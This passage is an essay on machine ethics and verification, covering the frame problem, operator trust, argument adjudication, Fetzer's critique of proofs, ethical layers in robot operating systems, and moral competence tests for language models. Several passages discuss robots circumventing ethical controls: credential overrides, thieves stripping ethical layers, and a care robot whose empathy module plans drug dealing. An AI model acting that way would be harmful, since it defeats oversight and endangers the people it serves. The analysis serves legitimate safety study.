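Briggs takes these two difficulties from a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot called R1 has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon that carries the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. Its successor, R1D1, considers the side effects of its actions, but the bomb goes off while it is still deducing that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot, R2D1, sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant, but runs out of time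 while listing the ones it should ignore.

Philosophers call this the frame problem, the question of how an agent can find the relevant consequences without working through all the irrelevant ones. The name first referred to a narrower problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, of how to state in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged. The event calculus handles the narrower problem with a default rule that states persist unless an event changes them, but it does not give a robot a way to decide which effects are worth computing.

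A robot with one rule needs to check only whether its path could bring anything into contact with the red tower, so it can ignore the walls. A cruder method is to keep a metre away from every tower it may not touch, which prevents most ways of toppling one without any reasoning about how towers fall. Keeping a distance works because the forbidden outcome has a location, so it can't help a robot obey a rule such as "Do not deceive the patient".

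The roboticist Ron Arkin proposed two other measures, which Briggs discusses. One lets an operator override the robot's ethical controls after entering credentials, so that investigators can later identify who did it. This would free a robot whose reasoning had stalled, but it gives control to a person who may be trying to misuse the robot. The other is a "guilt" counter, which goes up whenever the robot is told or detects that it has acted wrongly, and makes it more cautious from then on. The robot doesn't need to know what went wrong, but the counter only responds after the wrong act.

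### What does the operator believe?

A robot can also do wrong because somebody tells it something false. If it believes everything its operator says, a false statement about the red tower is enough to make the rule fail. Briggs therefore imagines a robot that trusts its own working sensors over what it is told. That protects it against false reports about colour or position, but its sensors can't detect who owns something or whether a doctor has approved a drug.

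The next version stops believing the operator altogether once it has received an unethical order. It is hard to fool but useless in practice. A user who has merely forgotten which tower is which cannot explain the mistake, because the robot no longer listens. Briggs concludes that the robot has to distinguish deliberate wrongdoing from error, and suggests that it find out three things:

1. Does the operator know the rule about other people's towers?
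2. Does the operator know that this command will destroy such a tower?
3. Does the operator, knowing both, still want the robot to obey?

The robot can ask the operator. If it says that going straight will knock down the red tower, an honest operator will probably apologise and change the order. A dishonest operator may lie again, and the robot then has to judge whether the operator is reliable from more of the operator's own statements.

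DCEC can express these questions because it has operators for knowledge, belief and desire. But under one of its rules, when one agent tells another something, the hearer concludes that the speaker believes it. A robot that reasons by this rule can suspect that its operator is mistaken, but it cannot suspect a lie without contradicting itself. Engineers would have to weaken the rule so that it applied only to speakers the robot had reason to trust.

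### Counting conflicting reports

Honest sources can disagree too, especially when they are machines with different sensors. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, propose an "adjudicator", an agent that collects conflicting reports and decides how strongly to believe each claim. It uses four levels of strength:

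- **Level 1:** at least one other agent believes the claim.
- **Level 2:** believing it is also more reasonable than withholding judgement.
- **Level 3:** believing it is also more reasonable than believing its opposite.
- **Level 4:** every agent believes it.

Their test case concerns a military squad that suspects terrorists of using an old hospital building to prepare an attack. The adjudicator has to say whether destroying the building would comply with the doctrine of double effect. Only the clause about net benefit is in doubt, and it holds only if there are attackers inside and no civilians. Four reports arrive in turn:

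| Source | Report | Does the clause hold? | Strength of "no" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude drone | Nobody is inside | No | 3 |
| Low-altitude drone with a bug | Somebody is both inside and not inside | Withholds judgement | 2 |
| Radar that sees through walls | Two people are assembling a weapon | Yes | 1 |
| Low-altitude drone, repaired | They are civilians with a car engine | No | 3 |

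The adjudicator ends with a level-3 belief that the clause fails, so it correctly does not approve the attack. But that belief rests on two contradictory reports. The high-altitude drone wrongly reported that the building was empty, while the repaired drone reported that civilians were in it. Both reports imply that the clause fails. If the high-altitude drone had correctly reported that it could not see inside, there would have been one vote on each side, and the adjudicator's belief in the right answer would have weakened to level 1.

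This happens because a belief counts as "more reasonable" than its rival when more agents hold it. (The formula as printed requires only that somebody holds the belief if anybody holds the rival one, so a single supporter could match a hundred opponents.) The repaired drone had looked through a window and recognised the supposed weapon as a car engine, which explains away the radar's report. A human commander would give that great weight, but here it counts as only one vote. Two more radars making the same mistake as the first would have given the attack a majority.

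Bringsjord and colleagues require their agents to justify what they report, and intend the adjudicator to weigh these arguments. This is their answer to theorems showing that no method of combining simple yes-or-no judgements meets a set of reasonable conditions. However, the four levels do not yet use the justifications. Bringsjord and colleagues also assume that each device can turn its sensor data into the right formulas, and leave that problem to researchers in perception.

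The permission rule would have been a better safeguard here than the count. The devices supporting the clause never outnumbered those contradicting it, so an agent that required clear support before destroying a building would not have done so at any stage.

### Fetzer's argument against program verification

Even with true and complete information, the robot's software has to run on a machine. Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, argued that no proof can guarantee what happens then. The philosopher's argument has roughly these steps:

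1. An algorithm is a logical structure, so deduction can establish its properties.
2. A program running on a computer is a physical model of an algorithm, and works by cause and effect.
3. Deduction alone cannot establish what a physical thing will do. That also takes observation, which never gives certainty.
4. So no proof can guarantee how a running program will perform.

For example, an engineer may prove that a program signals a pump to deliver 5 millilitres of painkiller, but the pump could still deliver 7 if its valve is worn.

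The article caused an uproar among computer scientists. Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989), in *Editorial Process Verification*, objected that verification had never been offered as an absolute guarantee, though some of its advocates had come close to claiming one. The reading list *Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, as saying that if the program, the compiler and the hardware were all proved correct, confidence in the results would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Fetzer's argument depends on this exception, which should also cover mechanical failures such as worn valves and broken wheels.

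In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) refutes the claim that program verification is always impossible. To verify a program is to compare it with a specification. If the specification is a logical truth, such as "the pump delivers 5 millilitres or it does not", every real program on every real machine provably satisfies it. However, this counterexample relies on a specification that has no practical use.

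Bringsjord, whose method depends on proofs about programs, replied in 2015 that Fetzer's position refutes itself. He accepts that real-world causes are messy and unreliable, but compares Fetzer to someone who uses a rule of inference to argue that the same rule is invalid. One way to support this charge is to note that readers check Fetzer's argument with their brains, which are physical and sometimes misfire. If physical unreliability prevents anyone from verifying a program, it should also prevent anyone from verifying the argument.

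This works against anyone who thinks a proof is worthless unless it gives complete certainty. Fetzer could answer that an argument may be convincing without being infallible, but the engineer could then say the same about the pump. In a later post to an online forum, Fetzer insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. Engineers also do applied mathematics when they calculate the load on a bridge. Their calculation proves something about a model of the bridge, and they test the steel as well.

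Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, concludes that the argument succeeds only against people who would give up testing once they had a proof. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a full proof of its functions, still test it. They test the code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations the proof does not cover, the kernel's speed, and how it works with other software. They also test whether its interface does what people intended, which the proof cannot show because it starts from a written specification.

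Paulson adds that testing suits physical machines better than software. A driver who takes a car round the block can predict fairly well how it will climb a hill. Software is more like a car that drives well but explodes if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. Engineers therefore have reason to prove what they can about a robot's program and to test its pumps, wheels and sensors. For the conditional guarantee, this means that proof alone can never establish the robot's obedience, which depends partly on motors and wires.

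### Ethics in the operating system

A robot may also act against its prover's conclusions because another program controls its actions. *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2015) describes a fictional company in 2084 that uses robots to care for dying patients. The company installs a module for "deep empathy", which its managers consider harmless. One patient has a young daughter who will be left with nothing. To provide for her, the module selects a plan from a television drama in which the robot would make and sell illegal drugs.

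Govindarajulu and Bringsjord want an "ethical substrate" in every robot's operating system, between the sensors and motors below and all other modules above. Every planned action would have to pass through it, and so would every new or updated module. They illustrate the advantage with a robot that has two modules, one for empathy and one for gathering information:

1. The robot takes care of the patient's needs. This is the empathy module's duty, and the example lists it as a fact too.
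2. The patient needs money. From the information module.
3. The robot gives the patient money. From lines 1 and 2, and the robot's rule that caring for somebody who needs money means giving it.
4. The robot has money to give. From line 3.
5. The robot sells drugs or does something legal to earn money. From line 4, and the robot's list of ways to get money.
6. The robot can do nothing legal to earn it. From the information module.
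7. The robot sells drugs. From lines 5 and 6.
8. The robot acts illegally. From line 7.

The robot's own code forbids illegal acts. Checking each module by itself reveals no problem, because the check leaves out the robot's code and the other module. When a standard theorem prover checked everything together, it found a contradiction.

The example is not strictly a contradiction in standard deontic logic (SDL), which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use for it. The robot acts illegally and ought not to, and those two facts are consistent. A contradiction follows only with the further premise that the robot obeys the ban, the same kind of premise that the hospital proof needed. The premise makes sense here because the engineers want to know whether the robot can carry out all its instructions at once, but they have to include it explicitly in the check.

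Their suggestion for repairs is riskier. When the substrate finds a contradiction, it could look for the smallest number of changes that makes the premises consistent. Deleting the empathy module's duty might be a small change, but so is deleting the ban on illegal acts, and a repair program that only counted changes might well delete the ban. The engineers would have to mark the robot's own code as off limits to repairs.

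The substrate would protect a hospital against careless suppliers better than against thieves. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also imagine terrorists who steal a military robot and remove ethical controls that run above the operating system. Building the controls into the operating system makes this harder, but a thief with enough skill could replace the operating system too.

The soda-can problem also arises at this level. A layer just above the motors receives commands such as "turn the wheels forwards", which aren't marked as ethical or unethical. To decide which ones to block, it has to predict what will happen when the wheels turn. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their lab's layered system did not meet the requirement, because its ethical reasoning considered only situations that the first layer had flagged.

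### A robot that stops

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a simpler layer of this kind on a real four-wheeled robot meant to inspect nuclear sites. Ordinary, unverified navigation software plans the route, and a separate safety agent monitors the distance sensor. If an obstacle comes within 5 centimetres, the agent sends a stop signal, and a small relay program between the navigation software and the wheels replaces every speed command with zero.

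Using a model checker, they proved that the agent satisfies this property:

□(B too_close → ◇B stopped)

As before, □ means "always". ◇ means "eventually", and B means "the agent believes". The formula means that whenever the agent believes it is too close to something, it will eventually believe it has stopped. The original requirement was that the robot stop immediately, but the model checker cannot handle explicit times.

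The second B matters more. The agent's program has a single plan. When the agent believes that it is too close, it sends the stop command and then adds the belief that it has stopped, without checking the wheels. If the brakes failed and the robot rolled into a barrel of waste, the property would still hold. Benjumea and colleagues separately proved that a model of the relay program sends zero speed when it has received a stop signal. They did not verify the processing of sensor data, the software that carries messages between programs, or the operating system.

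Tests partly closed the gap between the proof and the real robot. In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, sometimes while it was driving, and it stopped every time it detected one within the limit. In simulation, the safety agent intervened so often that they had to adjust the navigation software. They also point out that a robot may stop in a dangerous place, such as next to a source of radiation, so even perfect stopping does not guarantee safety.

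This project is fairly typical of the field. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that examined eleven case studies, including a firefighting drone, a triage assistant and an underwater vehicle. The clearest successes are robots in closed factories and warehouses, where engineers control the surroundings. Elsewhere, the paper describes a "reality gap" between models and machines. One project had 20 formal requirements for a robot arm for catching space debris, and some that seemed to hold in simulation ran into the limits of the hardware.

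Perception is the hardest part to verify, partly because nobody has a good way to specify it. A car may mistake a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. Errors also differ in importance. Mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign delays the car by a few seconds, while mistaking it for a 30 mph speed limit could kill somebody, but a simple accuracy score counts each as one error. Farrell and colleagues recommend combining proofs, simulations, physical tests and monitoring of the robot as it runs, though they say nobody yet knows how to merge such different evidence into one measure of confidence. Their roadmap places certified robots that combine logic with machine learning more than 20 years away.

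### When proofs become cheap

That estimate may be too pessimistic about the proofs themselves. The workshop met in June 2024, when formal verification still took years of expert labour, such as the roughly 20 person-years needed for the seL4 proof. Language models can now write formal proofs about software, which should reduce that labour. A computer can check each proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

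A robot's supplier could then send a new proof with every software update. Engineers could also try to verify the layers that Benjumea and colleagues had to leave out. But a whole robot is still harder to verify than a single program, because it runs many programs at once that exchange messages. For example, a proof that one program cannot crash with a memory error would not show that its messages reach the others in time.

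Making proofs easier does not help anyone choose what to prove. A robot that never crashes can still follow code J and end its patient's life support, and the safety agent's property was easy to prove partly because it specified so little about the wheels. A language model can suggest better properties, such as one that includes the wheels' reported speed, but the hospital still needs knowledge of the ward to decide whether a property covers what it cares about.

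A proof also does not guarantee that the robot's inputs are true. A result that holds for every input holds for false ones too, so the program will not crash when somebody lies to it about who owns the red tower. The robot needs another source of information, such as the absent owner, to find out that the statement is false.

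## How much of moral competence can formal methods capture?

To ask the absent owner about the red tower, the robot has to notice that ownership matters, work out whom to ask, and phrase the question so that the owner understands it. These abilities are part of moral competence, the capacities to recognise, judge, act on and discuss what is morally at stake. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle and the roboticist Matthias Scheutz divide moral competence into five elements, which they present as what ordinary people expect of one another. They don't claim to define "true" moral competence.

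| Element | What it involves | An example from a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A system of norms | Knowing which rules and values apply where, and which matter most | Speak quietly at night, but shout if there is a fire |
| Moral vocabulary | Concepts and words for norms, violations and responses to them | Distinguishing a mistake from negligence |
| Moral cognition and affect | Detecting violations, judging who is to blame, and perhaps feeling something about it | Blaming a nurse less for skipping a check because an alarm went off elsewhere |
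| Moral decision and action | Choosing what to do in the light of norms | Deciding whether to give a painkiller when no doctor answers |
| Moral communication | Criticising, explaining, justifying and apologising | Telling a patient why her drug came late |

A robot can have some of these elements without the others, and it needs neither consciousness nor a metaphysically free will to have them.

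The logicians and the psychologists began as partners in a project on moral competence in robots, which the US Office of Naval Research funded in 2014. Scheutz led it from Tufts University, with Malle at Brown and Bringsjord at Rensselaer as co-leaders. Malle's laboratory would study how moral competence works in people, computer scientists would build it into robots, and the laboratory would then test whether people trusted the results. In the interview Brown used to announce the project, Malle said he expected a network of many processes and declined to call the goal an algorithm. He thought it a "grave mistake" to look for a single moral module in the brain or to build one in a robot.

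### Learning what the rules are

According to Malle and Scheutz, people recognise which norms apply from cues such as the place, the time of day and who is present. They keep updating their norms and arrange them in a hierarchy in which concrete rules serve general values and the order of importance changes with the situation.

Logicians can already formalize much of moral competence. A conditional duty, O(q | p), ties a norm to its context, and defeasible rules let one norm override another. Differences in the strength of duties are harder to express. All duties in standard deontic logic (SDL) are equally binding, whereas *Think and Do the Right Thing* (Scheutz and Malle, 2014) describes human obligations as having different priorities and strengths. Engineers can represent these differences with numbers, as Dennis and colleagues did for their unmanned aircraft, but someone has to choose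 the numbers.

Logic is less help when a robot has to learn a norm that nobody wrote down. Suppose it observes that nineteen of the twenty nurses on a ward lower their voices after ten o'clock. It cannot deduce a duty to whisper, because in SDL "ought" does not follow from "is". A statistical rule would not be enough either, because nineteen of the nurses may also wear watches, and the one without a watch has broken no norm. Malle and Scheutz mention two other kinds of evidence, what people expect of one another and whom they sanction. If colleagues frown at the nurse who talks loudly and ignore the one without a watch, there is probably a norm about whispering. DCEC can represent this evidence with its belief operators, but the conclusion is still a guess the robot may have to withdraw.

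Moral vocabulary also goes well beyond "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden" to include words for people's qualities, for violations, and for responses such as blaming, excusing and forgiving. An engineer can easily add a predicate called "forgives", but it means nothing without axioms that specify, for example, whether one can forgive somebody who did nothing wrong, or forgive on another person's behalf. Each such word needs an analysis like the eight conditions that Bringsjord's group wrote for weakness of will.

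### Judging what somebody did

Malle and Scheutz give the example of Sharon, who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About 75% of people judge that she did so intentionally. Learning that she was homeless and needed a shirt removes the remaining doubt. If people learn instead that she forgot to take the shirt off before leaving the fitting room, they conclude that it was an accident.

DCEC can state this difference with its operators for knowledge and intention. But blame comes in degrees, and one fact can affect it in two ways. Sharon's need for a shirt makes it more certain that she took it on purpose, yet it would also lead many people to blame her less. The theory of blame developed by Malle and two colleagues covers causes, intentions, reasons and what the person could have done differently, but in 2014 Malle's laboratory was only beginning to formalise it.

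The robot also has to translate "she forgot to take it off" into a formula meaning that Sharon did not intend to take the shirt. Malle and Scheutz suggested a simplified approach that looks for verbs such as "forgot", but this would fail on "she claimed she forgot". A language model is much better at such sentences, though it may still mistranslate some.

A logic has no feelings, but that may not prevent a robot from making moral judgements. Malle and Scheutz find no compelling evidence that people need emotion to make them, and argue that a robot sensitive to the right information could do without it. However, robots may need to *express* their judgements with suitable intensity. If a robot calmly remarks that a man "deserves a significant amount of blame" for hitting a child in the face, its listeners may be upset by the tone even if they agree.

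### A painkiller without permission

The logicist approach has developed decision and action further than the other elements, but a case from Scheutz and Malle shows where it runs into difficulty. A robot looks after a largely immobile patient at home. One morning the patient is in excruciating pain and asks for medication. The robot knows the drug would be harmless, but it must first get permission from a remote supervisor, and the connection is down.

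1. ¬permission → O¬give. Given: without permission, the robot ought not to give the drug.
2. pain → O(give). Given: if the patient is in pain, the robot ought to give it.
3. ¬permission. Given.
4. pain. Given.
5. O¬give. From lines 1 and 3.
6. O(give). From lines 2 and 4.

SDL's axiom against conflicting duties makes lines 5 and 6 contradictory. Scheutz and Malle suggest that the robot could resolve the contradiction using "ought implies can": it cannot obtain permission, so it has no duty to obtain it. They then let the robot drop line 1 as well, but this doesn't follow. Someone who cannot get a driving licence has no duty to get one, yet still may not drive without it. The robot can either give the drug or withhold it, so "ought implies can" does not rule out either duty on its own.

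The robot needs to judge whether this pain matters more than this procedure. Scheutz and Malle observe that a human carer's decision would probably depend on how severe the pain was, and perhaps also on the carer's empathy, willingness to ignore strict orders, and ability to justify the decision to the supervisor afterwards. If the overseers had foreseen the broken connection, they could have written an exception. Scheutz and Malle conclude that a fixed set of rules is "not sufficient" for robots that live among people.

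Scheutz and Malle also took a first step in software with DIARC, their robot control system, in which each script of actions can include a list of forbidden ones. If the next action is on the list, the robot looks for an alternative. If it finds none, it consults a "moral reasoner", if one is installed, on whether to override the ban. They do not specify how that component should weigh pain against procedure, which is the hard part of the example.

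### Explaining oneself

People expect someone who broke a rule on purpose to give reasons that justify it, and someone who broke it by accident to give causes that excuse it. A readable proof suits the deliberate case. If the robot gave the painkiller without permission, it could show the supervisor which duty it put first and why. But if it dropped a tray on the patient's foot, a proof that carrying the tray was permissible would sound like a refusal to apologise.

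How people receive a justification also depends on who they think wrote it. *A moral Turing test* reports experiments in which people read justifications for moral and other choices, some written by humans and some by language models. Participants identified the source better than chance, but less than 75% of the time. They had no overall preference for the human justifications, and favoured the models' in particularly difficult moral cases. But they were less likely to agree with a justification if they *believed* it came from AI, whether or not it did. A robot with a flawless proof may therefore fail to persuade a patient's family, and proof systems have no rules for handling that failure.

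### Does a proof certify only part of competence?

These gaps suggest an objection to the logicist approach:

1. Moral competence includes noticing what matters, learning graded and local norms, and responding to people.
2. None of these consists in deriving conclusions from a given code.
3. A proof that an action is permissible shows only what follows from a given code and the recorded facts.
4. So the proof certifies only part of moral competence.

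Schmiljun (2019), in *Moral Competence and Moral Orientation in Robots*, objects that Malle and Scheutz treat the elements of moral competence as separate objects that designers can swap or leave out. He prefers the psychologist Georg Lind's definition of moral competence as the ability to solve problems and conflicts on the basis of moral principles, through thinking and discussion rather than violence, deceit and force. Lind distinguishes this ability from moral orientation, which is a person's preference for some principles over others.

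The objection to logicism still applies under the changed definition, because discussion is still a way of responding to people. Malle and Scheutz also have some evidence that a person can be strong in one element of moral competence and weak in another. Young children detect a number of norm violations but often have trouble fitting norms into their own plans.

The claim that noticing is not a derivation is only partly right. Given a code, a prover can help determine which facts matter, namely those that would change the verdict. If the code makes a drug's permissibility depend on allergies and says nothing about the weather, the robot should check for allergies and can ignore the rain. This method cannot reveal that something *missing* from the code matters. If no rule mentions fear, the robot will treat a patient's terror of needles like the weather. (Finding the relevant consequences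 in time is a further difficulty, the frame problem.)

Proofs can also cover more than permissibility. Engineers could try to prove that a robot never asserts anything it doesn't believe, or that it always answers a patient's question before continuing with its task. These are properties of communication, and a model checker can handle them just as it handles properties of movement. The argument therefore succeeds against treating a proof of permissibility as evidence of full competence, but Bringsjord and colleagues never promised full competence in 2006. It does not show that formal methods cannot help with the other elements.

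### When no rule settles every case

Particularists make the more radical objection that no fixed set of rules settles every case. For example, a patient's request for a painkiller is usually a reason to give it. If the patient is addicted to it, the request may be a reason for caution. If the addicted patient is dying, the addiction may no longer matter. Defeasible rules can represent each of these exceptions, but particularists expect that there will always be more.

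Suppose thirty yes-or-no features settled every moral verdict. There would be 2³⁰ possible cases, about a billion, and a list of the verdicts would be a finite code. A particularist who accepted the thirty features could claim only that no *short* code fits. That is possible, because there are far more ways of assigning verdicts to a billion cases than there are short codes. For nearly all of these assignments, even the shortest code would take about a billion bits. If the list of possible features has no end, as particularists tend to think, nobody could write even the full list of verdicts.

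However, people learn moral judgement from far fewer than a billion cases, and can then agree about many new ones. In 2000 the philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued that because people can learn this way, moral judgements must follow some pattern. The particularist can reply that a pattern may be learnable without being expressible as rules that anyone could use. Guarini's neural network from the 2005 symposium illustrates this possibility. But a hospital must also be able to revise its robot's judgements, and Guarini accepted that principles seem to matter for revision.

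Logicists can also reply that they can formalise any capacity somebody can describe exactly. This is true of a trained network, which consists of a finite set of numbers and operations that a logician could write out in formulas. But the formulas would be useless to overseers who wanted reasons in plain English, one of the original demands of 2006. The reply therefore shows that formalisation is possible in principle, but not that it preserves what made logic attractive. It also doesn't apply to a capacity that nobody has yet described exactly, such as knowing when a patient wants to be left alone.

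### Human psychology and practical wisdom

*On How to Build a Moral Machine* (2013) urged machine ethicists to look beyond logic and ethical theory and take account of data on how people make moral judgements. Paul Bello and Bringsjord wrote it, having developed the 2006 method with a third colleague. A machine that makes moral judgements needs concepts of free will, personhood and moral agency, and philosophers have no agreed account of any of them. Bello and Bringsjord did not expect a machine that both always did the right thing under some general ethical theory and explained itself in terms people could understand. They suggested starting instead from ordinary people's concepts and the structure of the human mind. As a case study, they built a computer model of people's intuitions about the self and causal responsibility, based on an earlier model of how people infer what others are thinking.

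Their argument is strongest for communication, because a robot that explains an accident has to use "could have" and "meant to" roughly as its listeners do. The argument is weaker as an account of what is right, since common intuitions may be prejudiced or inconsistent. Psychologists can tell the overseers that most people would blame Sharon less if she were homeless, but the overseers still have to decide whether most people are right. The proposal also relies on formal methods, because a computer model of human judgement is a formal object.

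In 2016, Bringsjord considered a harder case, the practical wisdom that Aristotle called *phronesis*. In *Can Phronetic Robots be Engineered by Computational Logicians?*, he describes it as reasoning that is "holistic, affective, balanced, and creative". Engineering it would require formalising this informal description, and he offers an initial formalisation that draws on Aristotle, Kant and his own account inspired by Leibniz. He answers the title's question "No", but adds that logicians can build a "zombie" phronetic robot, and that his laboratory has videos of one. In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves like a conscious person but has no inner experience.

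On this view, logic can capture the behaviour of a wise agent, but a robot built that way lacks something that real wisdom requires. This would concern Malle and Scheutz less, because they think that if a robot's actions clearly show that it cares, through what it attends to, prioritises and helps with, those actions will count for more than the internal structure that produces them. A patient may well agree. The practical question is then how much wise behaviour the robot can produce. A video of a robot succeeding in chosen situations is like a program passing chosen tests, and in 2006 Bringsjord's group rejected such tests as a basis for trust.

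### A proved floor

The best reply to the objection about partial competence is that a guaranteed minimum is still useful. A hospital could value a proof that its robot never gives a drug the code forbids, and leave comforting patients to the nurses. Since moral competence has distinct parts, engineers can certify one part first.

The reply works best for robots with narrow jobs. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2026) argues that nobody can write and enforce rules for every situation that general-purpose AI agents will face, just as nobody can for people, and that any set of prescriptions will be incomplete and need interpretation. He accepts that restricting what an agent can do, or where, would reduce the problem, but it would also make the agent much less useful. A robot that only carries drugs along three corridors already has such restrictions.

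Even there, the minimum standard that can be proved depends on the rest of moral competence. The rule against giving drugs without permission seems well suited to proof, but it leaves the patient at home in agony when the connection fails and the robot can't get permission. Somebody has to notice that the rule is doing harm and explain this to a person who can change it. If the robot can't, the hospital needs a human close enough to do it.

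### Performance and competence in language models

Language models, by contrast, learn from text, without a code written in formulas, and give fluent answers to moral questions. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, ask what tests would show that this fluency reflects competence. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. As *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains, they worry about a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

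UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the university where co-author Joshua May works, reports that models have given opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to reply briefly in their own words or pick from multiple choices. Haas and colleagues therefore want to run each scenario many times with different details and wording. A model's verdict on lying to a spouse, for example, should change if the lie protects a surprise party, because people usually accept such lies, but not if the lie is told on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. The scenarios should also be new, because models have probably been trained on existing ones and the commentary on them. Haas and colleagues suggest separate tests for different cultures, because morality varies between them.

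A logicist robot would pass the Monday test automatically. Suppose its premises never mention the day and are all true in some situation where the robot may give a drug. If that situation occurs on a Monday, the premises are still true and the robot may still give the drug. So adding "it is Monday" to the premises cannot let the robot prove that giving the drug is forbidden.

The prover is also immune to changes of wording, because it works on formulas. But if a language model translates the words into formulas, sensitivity to wording returns at that stage. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly changed the wording of 30 moral scenarios. Models' ratings then matched people's significantly less well, though the size of the drop varied between models. The study measured agreement with people, not correctness, but it suggests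 that a model can misjudge how much a small change matters.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a strong sense of "moral competence" that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current language models lack it. A theorem prover lacks it too, as Bringsjord concedes with the word "zombie".

### Finding what matters in an unprepared scenario

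Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested the ability to notice what matters morally. They asked six language models and people without philosophical training to do five things for each scenario: identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help. Other people then chose the better of two answers on each count.

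The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published studies and 590 judges. The second used 12 new scenarios, which mixed relevant features with irrelevant details, and 586 judges. It also included answers from professional philosophers. To make the new scenarios, the researchers took 30 stories from an unpublished collection of 351 and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language that might give the answer away. An expert in moral philosophy then picked the best 12.

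Kilov and colleagues report each model's strength as a number β, with the untrained people at 0. The chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one is then 1/(1 + e^(−β)). For identifying relevant features, their figures convert as follows:

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
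| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

On the published scenarios, no model did significantly worse than the untrained people on any of the five tasks. On the new scenarios, three models did worse at identifying relevant features and two did worse at weighing them, but none differed significantly from people at giving reasons or reaching conclusions. This fits the view that noticing relevant features is a separate skill, and that whoever prepares a scenario has already done much of the noticing.

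The differences are modest, however, and the comparison has several weaknesses. The researchers chose the best of several human answers for each scenario, so these answers were not typical. The new scenarios were unfamiliar and also lacked the cues present in the old ones, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of memorised examples from that of highlighted features. The judges also rated the philosophers no better than the untrained people. Perhaps philosophers are no better at this, or perhaps judges without training can't tell the difference. Either way, the study measured which answers people prefer, and those may not be the right ones.

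All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Lazar, a co-author of the study, now thinks that language models are much closer to some aspects of moral competence than most people believe, and that they probably reason about morality better than the median human. He used to regard machine ethics as mostly a waste of time, and he counts translating Kant's categorical imperative into a programming language among the field's "obviously ludicrous" proposals. He dismissed the field because machines then had nothing like the morally informed perception that even basic moral skill requires, but he says capable language models appear to have it.

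There is still little evidence about noticing what is morally relevant. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the ethical competence of language models between 2020 and 2025. Nearly all used scenarios whose relevant features had already been picked out, and by their assessment only one gave the model a raw stream of information. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more, an ability that the robot in the room of soda cans needed.

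Lazar also separates analytical competence, knowing which actions the reasons support, from practical competence, being disposed to take them. A model could explain well why the patient needs a painkiller and then, when controlling a robot, fail to bring it. Most of his group's work so far concerns analytical competence. Logicists face a similar gap between deriving a duty and acting on it, but they can narrow it by building a controller that blocks any action that hasn't been proved permissible. Nobody can derive such a rule from a language model's good answers.

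None of these studies tested a logic-based robot, so they cannot show whether adding a prover to a language model would make it more competent. One could test this by giving the same unprepared scenarios to a language model alone and to the same model connected to a prover. The prover should help when the model's output includes the patient's fear of needles but leaves out the rule about consent. It would not help if the output left out the fear, because the formulas would then describe a patient who is not afraid.
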